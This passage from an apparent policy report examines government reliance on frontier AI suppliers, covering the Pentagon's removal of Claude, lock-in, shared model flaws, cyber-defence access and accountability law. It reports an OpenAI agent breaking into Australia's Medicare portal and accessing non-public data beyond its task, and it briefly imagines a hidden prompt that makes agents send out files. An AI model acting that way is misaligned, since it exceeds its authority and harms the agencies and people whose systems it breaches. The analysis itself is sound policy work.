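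Once a model is approved, programmers build other software around it. The military uses Palantir's Maven Smart System to analyse intelligence and find targets, and developers had built many of its prompts and workflows with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. To remove Anthropic's technology, Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the system, according to a source in Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*.

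Differences in data formats add to the work of switching models. Suppose one program asks a model to list the vehicles mentioned in a report with their coordinates, and a second program puts them on a map. If a new model writes the coordinates in a different order, the vehicles appear in the wrong place. Engineers therefore have to retest every step that uses the model's output.

Staff also get used to a particular model. An IT contractor told Military Times that the department's technical staff hated the order because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI." Some users had built their own agents to search large amounts of data and expected to lose them in the switch.

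An agency can also lose the ability to do the work without the supplier. After the order, some Pentagon staff went back to searching data by hand in Excel, which was slow but still possible because they had used Claude for only a year or two. In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, Sitaraman, a law professor, and Pascal, a former White House official, describe how the federal government's own technical capacity shrank over many years as it contracted out work and came to depend on expensive consultants, whose work varied in quality. An agency without engineers also has trouble judging whether a supplier's price is fair.

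### The seven-month phase-out of Claude

The Pentagon twice moved its deadline for removing Anthropic. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) links the change to two nearly identical memos by Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer. Both gave the military 180 days, but the second restarted that period and omitted the description of Anthropic as an unacceptable supply-chain risk.

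| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth allows six months, until 27 August |
| 6 March | Davies' first memo moves the deadline to 2 September |
| 2 April | Her second memo moves it to 29 September |
| 21 May | The Air Force issues its own order |
| June | The Pentagon has moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows |
| 9 July | The Air Force Research Laboratory tells contractors to remove Claude by 1 September |
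| 10 September | About 90 percent of the move is complete |
| 5 October | The Pentagon announces that it has stopped using Anthropic's products |

The first memo covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Only Davies could grant exemptions, and only for critical missions with no viable alternative. Contractors also had to remove Claude from their Pentagon work, and many had trouble finding where it was used. Software companies build on each other's products, so a contractor may not know that a program it bought sends requests to Claude.

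Some staff deliberately slowed the change. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, hoping the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Contractors had to decide whether to commit to a new model or remove Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly.

The Pentagon finished the move close to its final deadline, but the public evidence doesn't settle whether it was on time. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Emil Michael gave the 90 percent figure and said the Maven work had moved "months ago". According to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, the BBC's sources said the military was still using Claude, including through Maven, in the week before 5 October. That week began on 28 September, so the last use could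 have been a day before the deadline or several days after it. Michael had reason to make the move look smooth, and some of the BBC's sources were contractors who may have preferred Claude.

It is also unclear whether the announcement covered the National Security Agency, which is part of the department. A presidential memorandum in June allowed a waiver for the agency's use of Claude Mythos, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (2026).

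Neither the Pentagon nor its contractors have published the total cost. Palantir's Maven-related contracts, potentially worth over $1 billion, give a rough idea of how much the military relied on the platform but not of what it cost to rebuild. The move took less time than Saunders estimated, which suggests that the department sped up certification or that most systems needed less of it than he expected. Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than both. If he is right, the lasting loss of capability was small, and most of the cost came from the transition.

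The Pentagon became more dependent on Palantir while it was leaving Anthropic. On 9 March, three days after Davies' first memo, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote that Palantir's Maven would become a program of record, which gives it stable long-term funding. The News International's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* also reports that the Pentagon had already raised the ceiling on Palantir's 2024 contract from $480 million to $1.3 billion. The Pentagon can now replace the model inside Maven more easily than Maven itself.

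### Refusal, price and failure

A supplier might refuse a use or change its terms. Anthropic did not cut off the military during their dispute, and it offered to help the military switch suppliers. The dispute is therefore better evidence that a supplier can hold out over contract terms than that it will suddenly withdraw its model.

A supplier can also change how a model behaves without telling its users. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, writes that Anthropic had a policy that let it quietly worsen some answers for users who seemed to be training competing models. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected.

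In June Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which addresses both dangers. According to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*, it bars companies from disabling, degrading or modifying an AI system that the military depends on unless the government approves. This protects a unit using a model in an operation, but it could also delay an urgent repair.

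Accounts differ on whether agencies must end contracts with firms that repeatedly limit government use of their models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* says they must, while MeriTalk reports only that they may. A requirement would force an agency to give up a model even when it had no good replacement.

Switching costs also let a supplier raise its price. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency plans three years ahead and would have to spend $60 million to move to a competitor's equally good model. Its current supplier can then charge up to $20 million a year more than the competitor before the agency would save money by leaving.

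US agencies have so far paid very little for ChatGPT and Claude. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA, 2025) announced that agencies could have ChatGPT for $1 each. A new agreement replaced this offer on 1 October 2026. Until the end of 2028, agencies pay no licence fee and half the standard price for what they use. Civilian agencies could also get Claude for $1 per user, but that offer was due to end on 31 October after a one-month extension, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*.

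GSA describes the early offers as a way for agencies to try AI before committing to a long purchase. It credits its AI agreements with saving about $1.4 billion, or about $400 for each of the roughly 3.5 million federal employees given access. If GSA measured the savings against normal prices, suppliers could charge that much more by ending the discounts. But the new agreement has no minimum order, and competition between suppliers may keep prices down. No public evidence shows a frontier firm overcharging a security agency that couldn't switch suppliers.

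Whether an outage or a bankruptcy would stop an agency's work depends on where the model runs. If the developer runs it, a failure in the developer's data centre interrupts the agency's work too. A copy in the agency's own cloud can keep running after the developer has closed, although nobody would update it or fix newly found flaws. No frontier supplier to the Pentagon has gone bankrupt, so the evidence for the risk of bankruptcy is indirect, such as Anthropic's $70.7 billion of commitments for a single year. Michael worries that a sole supplier could gradually fall behind and leave soldiers with a worse model than their opponents have.

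### One flaw in many agencies

In 2003 Daniel Geer and six co-authors argued in *CyberInsecurity* that Microsoft's dominance had become a security risk. Most computers ran Windows, so an attacker who found one flaw could use it almost everywhere, and infected machines could quickly infect others. They compared this to a crop monoculture, in which a single disease can destroy the whole harvest. They also argued that Microsoft had tied its programs together in ways that made it harder for customers to leave. They proposed, among other measures, that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a government or a critical industry.

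A supplier's mistake can cause widespread disruption even without an attack. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. These were less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that other people depend on.

A frontier model could have a similar flaw. For example, an attacker might find a sentence that, when hidden in a document, makes any agent built on the model send out the files it is reading. A shared flaw could also do harm without an attack. If three intelligence agencies use the same model and it mistakes the same decoy for a missile launcher, their reports will seem to confirm each other. There is no public record of a flaw in a frontier model harming several security agencies at once, although the faulty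 tests at Irregular exposed four AI developers.

Suppose each model has a 5 percent chance per year of a flaw that disables it. If every agency uses the same model, the chance that they all lose it in a given year is 5 percent. If the agencies divide equally among three models with independent flaws, the chance that all three fail in the same year is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000, but the chance that at least one fails rises to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent. On average, 5 percent of agencies lose their model each year in either case, but with three models, failures are more frequent and usually affect only a third of the agencies.

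Dividing agencies among three models helps if the agencies can cover for each other, but it makes secrets harder to keep. If agencies on each model hold the same file and the flaw lets an attacker steal it, one flawed model is enough to expose the file. The relevant risk is then the 14 percent chance that at least one model has the flaw.

Models from different companies are also not fully independent, because developers train on much of the same public text and use similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. If 2 of the 5 percentage points in the example came from flaws that all three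 models share, using three suppliers would lower the chance of a total failure only from 5 to about 2 percent.

Concentration also has security benefits. When everyone uses the same product, a single fix protects them all, and a large developer can afford a better security team than a small one. An agency that adds a poorly protected second supplier to diversify may become easier to attack.

### Who gets the best models for cyber defence

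Frontier firms also decide who gets help finding software flaws before attackers do. Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because the model can write working attacks for the flaws it finds. Instead, it gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing. The 11 launch partners included Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

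The first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Brings Its Most Powerful Mythos AI Model To India*. That total counts flaws found rather than repaired, and the software stays open to attack until someone repairs it and users install the repair.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing. It chose ones whose software could cause a catastrophe if attackers broke into it, and estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. According to 9to5Mac, Anthropic consulted the US government for several weeks before the expansion, but the company itself set the security requirements for joining.

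The first group had no representatives from power, water, health care or communications, according to Catenaa, a minor news site. Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026) reports that communications companies and other infrastructure operators joined in June. A small water utility would still be unlikely to qualify, since few outsiders depend on its software. The utility benefits when a large vendor repairs a program it uses, but the control software written for its own pumps may go unchecked.

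OpenAI relies more on checking who the user is. In September it classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of hacking ability, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Under OpenAI's agreement with GSA, every verified federal, state, local or tribal government body in the United States can get a less restricted service, Daybreak Blue, at half price. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) explains that these bodies must apply separately for Daybreak Red, which helps users test whether an attack works. A county water authority could therefore seek help that it probably couldn't get through Project Glasswing. OpenAI still decides who gets Red. The agreement doesn't cover foreign governments or private hospitals, but the company has also promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for frontline cyber defenders worldwide.

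The argument for restricting these models is that defenders need time. Suppose criminals with a new model need five days to find a flaw in a piece of software, while the software's owner needs 30 days to repair it. If both get the model on the same day, the flaw stays open for 25 days after the criminals find it. With a 30-day head start, the owner could repair the flaw before the criminals start looking. Restriction works less well for software whose users are slow to install repairs, and it gives no protection if a rival developer releases an equally capable model. Anthropic itself planned to offer models of this class to all its customers eventually.

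The argument against restriction is that it lets private companies decide whose systems to protect first. Five of the 11 launch partners, Amazon, Broadcom, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, now own stock in Anthropic, although all five would belong on almost any list of important technology suppliers. A city with no contacts at Anthropic has nowhere to appeal if the company turns it down. Konwinski objects more to the companies' assumption that these choices are theirs to make than to any particular choice. He also thinks more researchers should study dangerous models, because outsiders find mistakes that a closed group misses.

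The danger of misuse justifies keeping a model that writes working attacks away from anonymous users, but it does not justify letting the developer alone decide which defenders to trust. A public body could apply the same security requirements and give reasons for its decisions.

Allied governments have less influence over suppliers than the American government does. By June, Project Glasswing had partners in more than 15 countries, but most countries still had none. 9to5Mac, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that NATO was among the new members. Even a government with access can lose it because of a decision in Washington, as the temporary export restrictions on Anthropic's models showed. Some allies use Maven to share intelligence with the United States, but they had no formal say when the Pentagon removed Claude from it. The American argument for limiting access is that each additional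 government with access gives spies another place to steal it. But allies share networks with American forces, so an unrepaired flaw in an ally's system can also put the United States at risk.

### Several suppliers, or a model the agency runs itself

| Alternative | Main cost | Risk it reduces most | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several commercial suppliers | Accreditation and testing for each model | One supplier refusing, failing or raising its price | All suppliers refuse, or their models share a flaw |
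| Open-weight model run by the agency | Computers, engineers and security testing | Withdrawal or changed terms | The model is weaker, and opponents can study it |
| Publicly owned model | Billions of dollars for training, plus permanent staff | Dependence on private owners | It falls behind, or officials misuse it |
| Nationalised firm | Compensation for the owners | Private refusal | Staff leave, and no private owner can object |

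The US government's NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to revise their purchasing so that they could quickly adopt models from several companies. Contracts with several companies do little to reduce dependence if each workflow still works with only one model. An agency also needs to run its important tasks on a second model regularly, correct the prompts that fail, and keep staff trained on both. The time an agency would need to switch models is therefore a better measure of its independence than the number of suppliers it has.

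A system that is easy to switch away from can also be less useful. One official told Vincent that he could do in 20 minutes with Claude at home what took four hours on government systems, partly because other programs could not connect directly to the models on GenAI.mil. He also said he couldn't build agents there. The department counts hundreds of thousands of them, so he may have meant a more capable kind. Staff who can only type questions into a chat window have little to rebuild when the model changes. Connecting the model to their email and databases will make it more useful to them but harder to replace.

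An agency can also run an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, on its own computers. The developer can't withdraw a copy the agency already has, and the agency decides when to update it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) tells national security agencies to adapt the best open-source technology as well as commercial products. But the agency has to pay for computers and for engineers who can test and repair the model. Opponents can download the same weights and search them for weaknesses in private. The Pentagon would also rule out Chinese models, which leaves fewer candidates. Open-weight models suit routine translation or document searches better than finding new software flaws.

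### Public ownership and nationalisation

Sitaraman and Pascal want the government to own data centres, train some of its own models and hire the people to run them, alongside the private firms. They would also regulate private AI companies somewhat like utilities, to encourage competition and prevent abuses of power. A government with its own engineers could test suppliers' claims and recognise a bad price. It could also build tools that have no commercial market, such as a model for a rare military sensor. Having its own models to fall back on would weaken a supplier's threat to leave, and they would only need to be good enough to keep essential work going.

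The phase-out of Claude supports part of this argument. The Pentagon could leave one private supplier only by depending on others, and it needed Palantir's help to make the switch. Public laboratories also rely on private suppliers. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, has used ChatGPT to speed up a preliminary model for fusion research, according to OpenAI.

Cost is the main practical obstacle to a publicly owned frontier model. Konwinski puts the full cost of training a new one in the billions of dollars, and a public developer would have to pay it again for each generation. He proposes a shared research centre funded by public and philanthropic money, but accepts that it would never match the largest firms' budgets. Existing public programmes are much smaller. The National AI Research Resource, a federal pilot, gives researchers computing power, but Sitaraman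 and Pascal consider it too small and not truly public. According to Ward & Berry's *Harden It or Ship It?*, NSPM-11 orders a plan for high-security government computing and a test range for national security AI. These would help agencies test and run models, but would not create a publicly owned one.

Nationalisation would give the state an existing frontier firm instead of a new one. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, warned in March that Silicon Valley could bring about "the nationalization of our technology" if it both took away white-collar jobs and turned against the military. At its $1.5 trillion valuation before the listing, Anthropic alone would cost 7,500 times the ceiling of its 2025 Pentagon agreement. The government could then lose much of what it paid for, because researchers can resign and join a competitor. It would also have to keep Anthropic's customers, because the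 Pentagon spends far too little on AI models to pay for the company's computing.

A more basic objection is that state ownership would give control of the model to a government that already has the power to use force. Anthropic could refuse to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance because the government did not own the company. If the same president controlled the army, the surveillance agencies and the model, officials could remove the model's safeguards without an outsider's consent. Voters may also find it harder to replace a government that can watch its opponents closely.

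Supporters of public AI can answer that private refusal is an unreliable check. Other firms soon agreed to the Pentagon's terms, so the military got its models anyway. Company owners can also change their minds, and no voter chose them. These are strong reasons not to rely on private firms alone, but they don't show that the state should own all of them. While several private firms remain, officials who want to misuse AI still need the help of a company whose owners and employees can object, resign or tell the press.

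Any arrangement that frees an agency from its suppliers, including a second commercial contract or a downloaded open-weight model, weakens the suppliers' power to refuse. A smaller public model beside private competitors would therefore have the same drawback as nationalisation, to a lesser degree. Congress could reduce this drawback by giving the model to a body separate from the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, with a legal duty to refuse uses that Congress had not authorised. The body's leaders would need protection from being dismissed at will by the president, but since 2020 the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to give agency heads that protection.

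## How firms are held to account, and where they escape it

Someone harmed by a security agency's AI, or by an AI firm's experiments, usually has no contract with the firm that made the model. To hold that firm to account, somebody outside it must first learn of the harm. A person or authority with standing (the legal right to act) must then take up the case and prove that the firm was responsible. The firm must also face consequences serious enough to change what it does.

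If the chances at each step are independent, the penalty a firm should expect is

E = d × s × r × F

Here d is the chance that outsiders learn of the harm, s the chance that someone with standing acts, r the chance that they prove the firm responsible, and F the cost to the firm. If d, s and r are each 50%, a $1 billion penalty has an expected cost of $125 million. Doubling the chance of discovery raises the expected cost as much as doubling the penalty does, and if there is no chance of discovery, the expected cost is zero however large the penalty.

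In the earlier investment example, a breach cost outsiders $45 billion. If the firm were liable for all of that, with the same even odds, its expected liability would be about $5.6 billion, on top of its own $5 billion loss. It would then spend $236 million on security instead of $161 million, still well short of the $391 million that is best for everyone.

When a few firms hold the expertise, outsiders have trouble at the first and third steps. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) observe in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the public relies on large developers to learn what the most advanced systems can do and how dangerous they are, and they expect this to continue even under strong regulation. In classified work, the agency holds the evidence instead. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, so even if it had wanted to report a harmful use, it might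 not have known of one.

| Step | In a firm's own tests | In classified use |
|---|---|---|
| Learning of the harm | The firm has the logs, and victims may notice nothing | The agency has the logs, and the supplier may see nothing |
| Standing | The victim can act once it knows | People under surveillance often can't show that they were targets |
| Proof | Outsiders need the firm's records and experts | The government can withhold secret evidence |
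| Cost | Penalties are often small beside revenue | Exemptions and special defences protect suppliers |

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent was researching medical spending for an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages, says the agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to Medicare's statistics portal.

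OpenAI later explained that the agent had found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact relatively minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

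| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
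| 24 September | The public learns of it | 97 |
| 6 October | OpenAI apologises at a parliamentary hearing | 109 |
| 10 November | The government announces plans for an AI regulator | 144 |

The Australian government learned of the breach from OpenAI, which found it only by searching its own records after the attack on Hugging Face. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at the October hearing that the breach might have stayed hidden if the company had not written to the agency. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on the search, which covers about 50 petabytes of data and uses around 7,000 dedicated processors. No outsider had the records, and few could have afforded to search them.

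OpenAI then waited at least 29 days before telling anyone in Australia. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*. Checking first can prevent false alarms, but the flaw stayed open in the meantime. Kwon conceded that the company should have given a warning even with only partial information.

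The government also lost time. OpenAI emailed an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, and nobody at Services Australia noticed for almost 36 hours. The agency rated the incident's impact "low", and the country's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the intrusion.

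Even the first official account was incomplete. Marles said in September that the agent's dealings with three other government websites seemed "entirely normal" and involved only public information. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state websites, some of it non-public.

As the victim, Services Australia could have complained to the police. The Australian Federal Police said in November that it had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The agency also had reasons to keep the matter quiet. Its head of cybersecurity told the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything without the other's consent.

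OpenAI had admitted what its agent did, but proving an offence would have been difficult. Australia's computer-crime offences generally require a person to intend the access and know that it is unauthorised, and OpenAI says its model took actions that the company did not intend. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties after Medicare*, an aggregated news story, states that the agent broke no current law, but Albanese did not answer directly when reporters asked him about this. Australia's data-breach law did not help either, because it puts the duty to report on the organisation that holds personal information, not on the intruder.

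OpenAI has faced no known fine or prosecution over the breach. The consequences have instead been a public apology, a costly search of its records and closer attention from legislators. Sam Altman declined to appear at the hearing. His presence would have attracted more coverage, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

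On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered. It plans a regulator that could impose significant penalties on AI companies, including those that don't report cybersecurity incidents quickly. The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply if a model did harm that its developer had not taken reasonable steps to stop. Prosecutors would no longer have to show that anyone at the company intended the harm.

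So far these are only plans. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the published recommendations call for officials to consider reporting deadlines but create no new duty. The government expects to bring its AI standards to parliament in 2027. It has not released the full review, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Outsiders therefore can't check Marles's claim that the review found Australia's cyber protections really good.

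A reporting law also has to give firms a reason to comply. Suppose a firm discovers an incident that carries a $10 million penalty and that outsiders have only a 10 percent chance of finding. Hiding it has an expected cost of $1 million, so hiding is cheaper than reporting. A regulator could reduce the penalty to less than $1 million for firms that report promptly, or add more than $90 million for concealment. According to HeadTopics, the Australian government is expected to give prompt reporters some protection.

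### Suing the developer

People injured by an AI model can sue its developer, usually for negligence or for selling a defective product, but they have to connect the injury to something the developer did. This can be difficult because an agency may have chosen the task, an integrator may have written the instructions, and several AI agents may have acted on them. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that courts are unlikely to hold developers liable for many harms that arise from interactions among agents, because the cause is so hard to attribute.

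People harmed by police use of AI often find it easier to sue the police agency than the company that supplied the software. Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after a facial-recognition search matched him to a shoplifter. He sued the city, which settled in 2024 for $300,000 and changed its rules on facial-recognition searches. He did not sue the software company, so the case gave the company little financial reason to improve its product. The software was much older than today's frontier models, but a suspect misidentified by a frontier model would face a similar choice of whom to sue.

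Military suppliers have an additional defence. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) concerned a Marine who drowned after a helicopter crash because he could not open the escape hatch. The US Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that the contractor knew about but the government did not.

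This defence is harder to use for a standard commercial model, because the government did not specify its design, but easier when the government asks for changes. If Google lowered a safety setting at the Pentagon's request, as its contract reportedly requires, and harm resulted, it could argue that the Pentagon had approved the feature that caused it. A developer that agrees to such changes may therefore be safer from lawsuits than one that sells its ordinary product.

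Suppliers of counterterrorism technology can also apply for protection under the SAFETY Act of 2002. If the Department of Homeland Security approves a product, the Act limits the seller's liability for a terrorist attack to the amount of insurance the department requires.

Secrecy can end a case before any of these defences matters. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers, journalists and human rights groups could not challenge a surveillance law because they could not show that the government was certain to intercept their communications. The government can also invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of court. The Supreme Court accepted the privilege in 1953, in a case brought by the widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash. The accident report, which the Air Force eventually declassified, described maintenance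 failures, and critics found little in it about the secret equipment on board.

These rules have a reasonable purpose, since a public trial could reveal how an army finds its targets. But they protect embarrassing information along with dangerous information, and outsiders can't tell which kind the government is withholding.

### Stockholders and attorneys general

Delaware lets only stockholders sue over a public benefit corporation's duty to balance profit against the public benefit. In a private company, the stockholders who sue must together own at least 2 percent of the shares. In a listed company, they must own 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's reported $1.5 trillion valuation, its listing therefore lowered the threshold from $30 billion to $2 million, which many investment funds and some individuals can meet.

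Shareholders who sued would still find it hard to win. Directors satisfy the duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and make a decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgement could approve. Anthropic defines its public benefit as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Directors could cite those words to justify either accepting or refusing a military contract. A hospital attacked with a stolen model could not sue under this law unless it owned enough shares.

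Stockholders can also sue a company that misled them about its risks, however small their stake. Such lawsuits compensate investors for a fall in the share price and give the company a reason to disclose dangers, though not necessarily to reduce them.

State attorneys general have more influence over OpenAI than over its competitors because a charity controls it. A charity's beneficiaries usually can't sue, so the attorney general acts for them. California and Delaware used this authority to obtain the conditions on OpenAI's 2025 recapitalisation, and they could go to court if OpenAI broke its promises. But they rely heavily on OpenAI to tell them what its safety committee knew and decided. Anthropic was never a charity, and Google and Meta are ordinary companies, so attorneys general can act against these three only under general consumer and corporate law.

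### Regulators and the size of their fines

The European Union's AI Act is the strongest general law on frontier AI. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market.

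The maximum fine for breaking these duties is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's 2026 revenue would be $32.6 billion if the second half matched the first, so its fine could reach about $978 million. The Act's highest fine, 7 percent, is for prohibited practices and would come to about $2.3 billion.

| Law | Maximum fine | Time Anthropic needs to earn it |
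|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 16 minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act | $3 million for a repeat violation | 48 minutes |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | 3 percent of revenue | 11 days |
| EU AI Act, prohibited practices | 7 percent of revenue | 26 days |

A fine worth 11 days of revenue is large enough for a board to notice. But a firm that would lose more than that by delaying a release might still risk the fine, especially if it expected a smaller one or none. Losing access to European customers would be a greater threat.

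The EU AI Act does not cover systems that a supplier or agency uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even when a private company provides them. If an army also buys a general-purpose model, the developer must still meet the Act's duties for the version it sells to the public, but the special military version and its use fall outside the Act. The Act does cover ordinary police work, but many of its rules for high-risk uses, which include much police and border work, don't apply until December 2027.

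California's SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train very large models to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The Medicare breach in Australia would probably not have counted, because the law covers, for example, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. New York's law sets a 72-hour deadline and takes effect in January 2027. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, so these laws may not last in their present form.

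Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 gives individuals standing to sue a company that collects their fingerprints or face scans without consent. They can claim $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless. In a 2022 settlement of a suit under the Act, Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition to police, agreed not to sell its database to most private companies nationwide. It also agreed not to supply Illinois police for five years. But the Act exempts contractors working for state and local government, so it is weakest when a company works directly for the police.

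The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate unfair or deceptive business practices throughout the United States. At the end of September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. The FTC can compel them to produce documents, which helps with the first and third steps. It usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates it. In 2019 Facebook paid $5 billion, about 9 percent of its previous year's revenue, after the FTC accused it of breaking an earlier order.

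The White House accord of September 2026 has no penalties of its own. The FTC could still act against a company that publicly claims to follow the accord and does not, because the company may be deceiving its customers. But Trump, who sponsored the accord, has already dismissed FTC commissioners from the other party. An agency this close to the president might go easy on a firm he likes or pursue one he dislikes.

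### Capture, or firms that wanted rules

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Companies can encourage this through lobbying and election spending. OpenAI's reported spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. Election spending has been much larger. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state AI laws, raised about $125 million in 2025, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were among the largest donors. Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The industry's money therefore supports competing policies, although much of it comes from a few wealthy firms and their executives.

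People also move between the firms and the government. Paul Nakasone joined OpenAI's board in 2024, soon after retiring as head of the National Security Agency. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned executives from OpenAI, Meta and Palantir as part-time officers. Paul Christiano led safety work at the US AI Safety Institute before he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. The government gains expertise it badly needs, and Christiano's knowledge should make him a better overseer. But an official who hopes to work for one of a handful of firms has a reason not to offend them.

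A government can also become lenient because it wants a firm's investment. Australia is trying to persuade AI companies to train models there, partly because it believes this would give the authorities more "access and influence". The same ministers would have to decide how severely to punish those companies. They announced tougher rules after the Medicare breach, which is evidence that the industry had not captured them, but left the details until later.

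Many firms may instead have sincerely wanted binding rules. In the racing models, a firm that would lose customers by slowing down alone can gain if a law slows everyone. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it would welcome mandatory incident reporting, and Anthropic publicly endorsed SB 53. A firm could want such rules out of concern for the public, or because an accident at a careless rival would damage the whole industry.

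Public endorsements can't settle the question, because even a firm hoping to weaken a law has reason to support it in general terms. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have let the attorney general seek damages when a developer's failure to take reasonable care led to a catastrophe. OpenAI opposed the bill, and Anthropic concluded only after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. SB 53, which the industry resisted less, has no comparable provision on damages. This is some evidence that firms accept rules more readily when the rules burden them less.

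A better test is whether a firm supports rules that its own past conduct would have broken. Under a three-day reporting deadline counted from 12 August, OpenAI would have been 26 days late in Australia. The rival reading would gain support if the company asked legislators for a short deadline, independent inspections and serious fines. Praising reporting in public while asking officials for a narrow definition of an incident would point to capture. Researchers would need the firms' private comments on draft laws and records of their meetings with officials. They could also see whether firms use a weak national law to replace stricter state ones, and whether a new regulator ever finds violations that the firms had not reported.

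Rules can also favour large firms without any improper influence. A compliance programme that costs $50 million a year would take about 0.15 percent of Anthropic's 2026 revenue, but 10 percent of a developer's revenue if it earns $500 million. Large firms might welcome such a rule for this reason alone. If a large firm supports exempting smaller rivals, that is evidence against this motive.

### Regulating the developer as a whole

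In a paper written before Ball joined the White House's science and technology office, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a rule that applies to large developers instead of to particular models or uses. They suggest, for example, covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for advanced AI. They expect only a few companies to qualify, so regulators could concentrate their limited staff and smaller developers would avoid the expense of complying.

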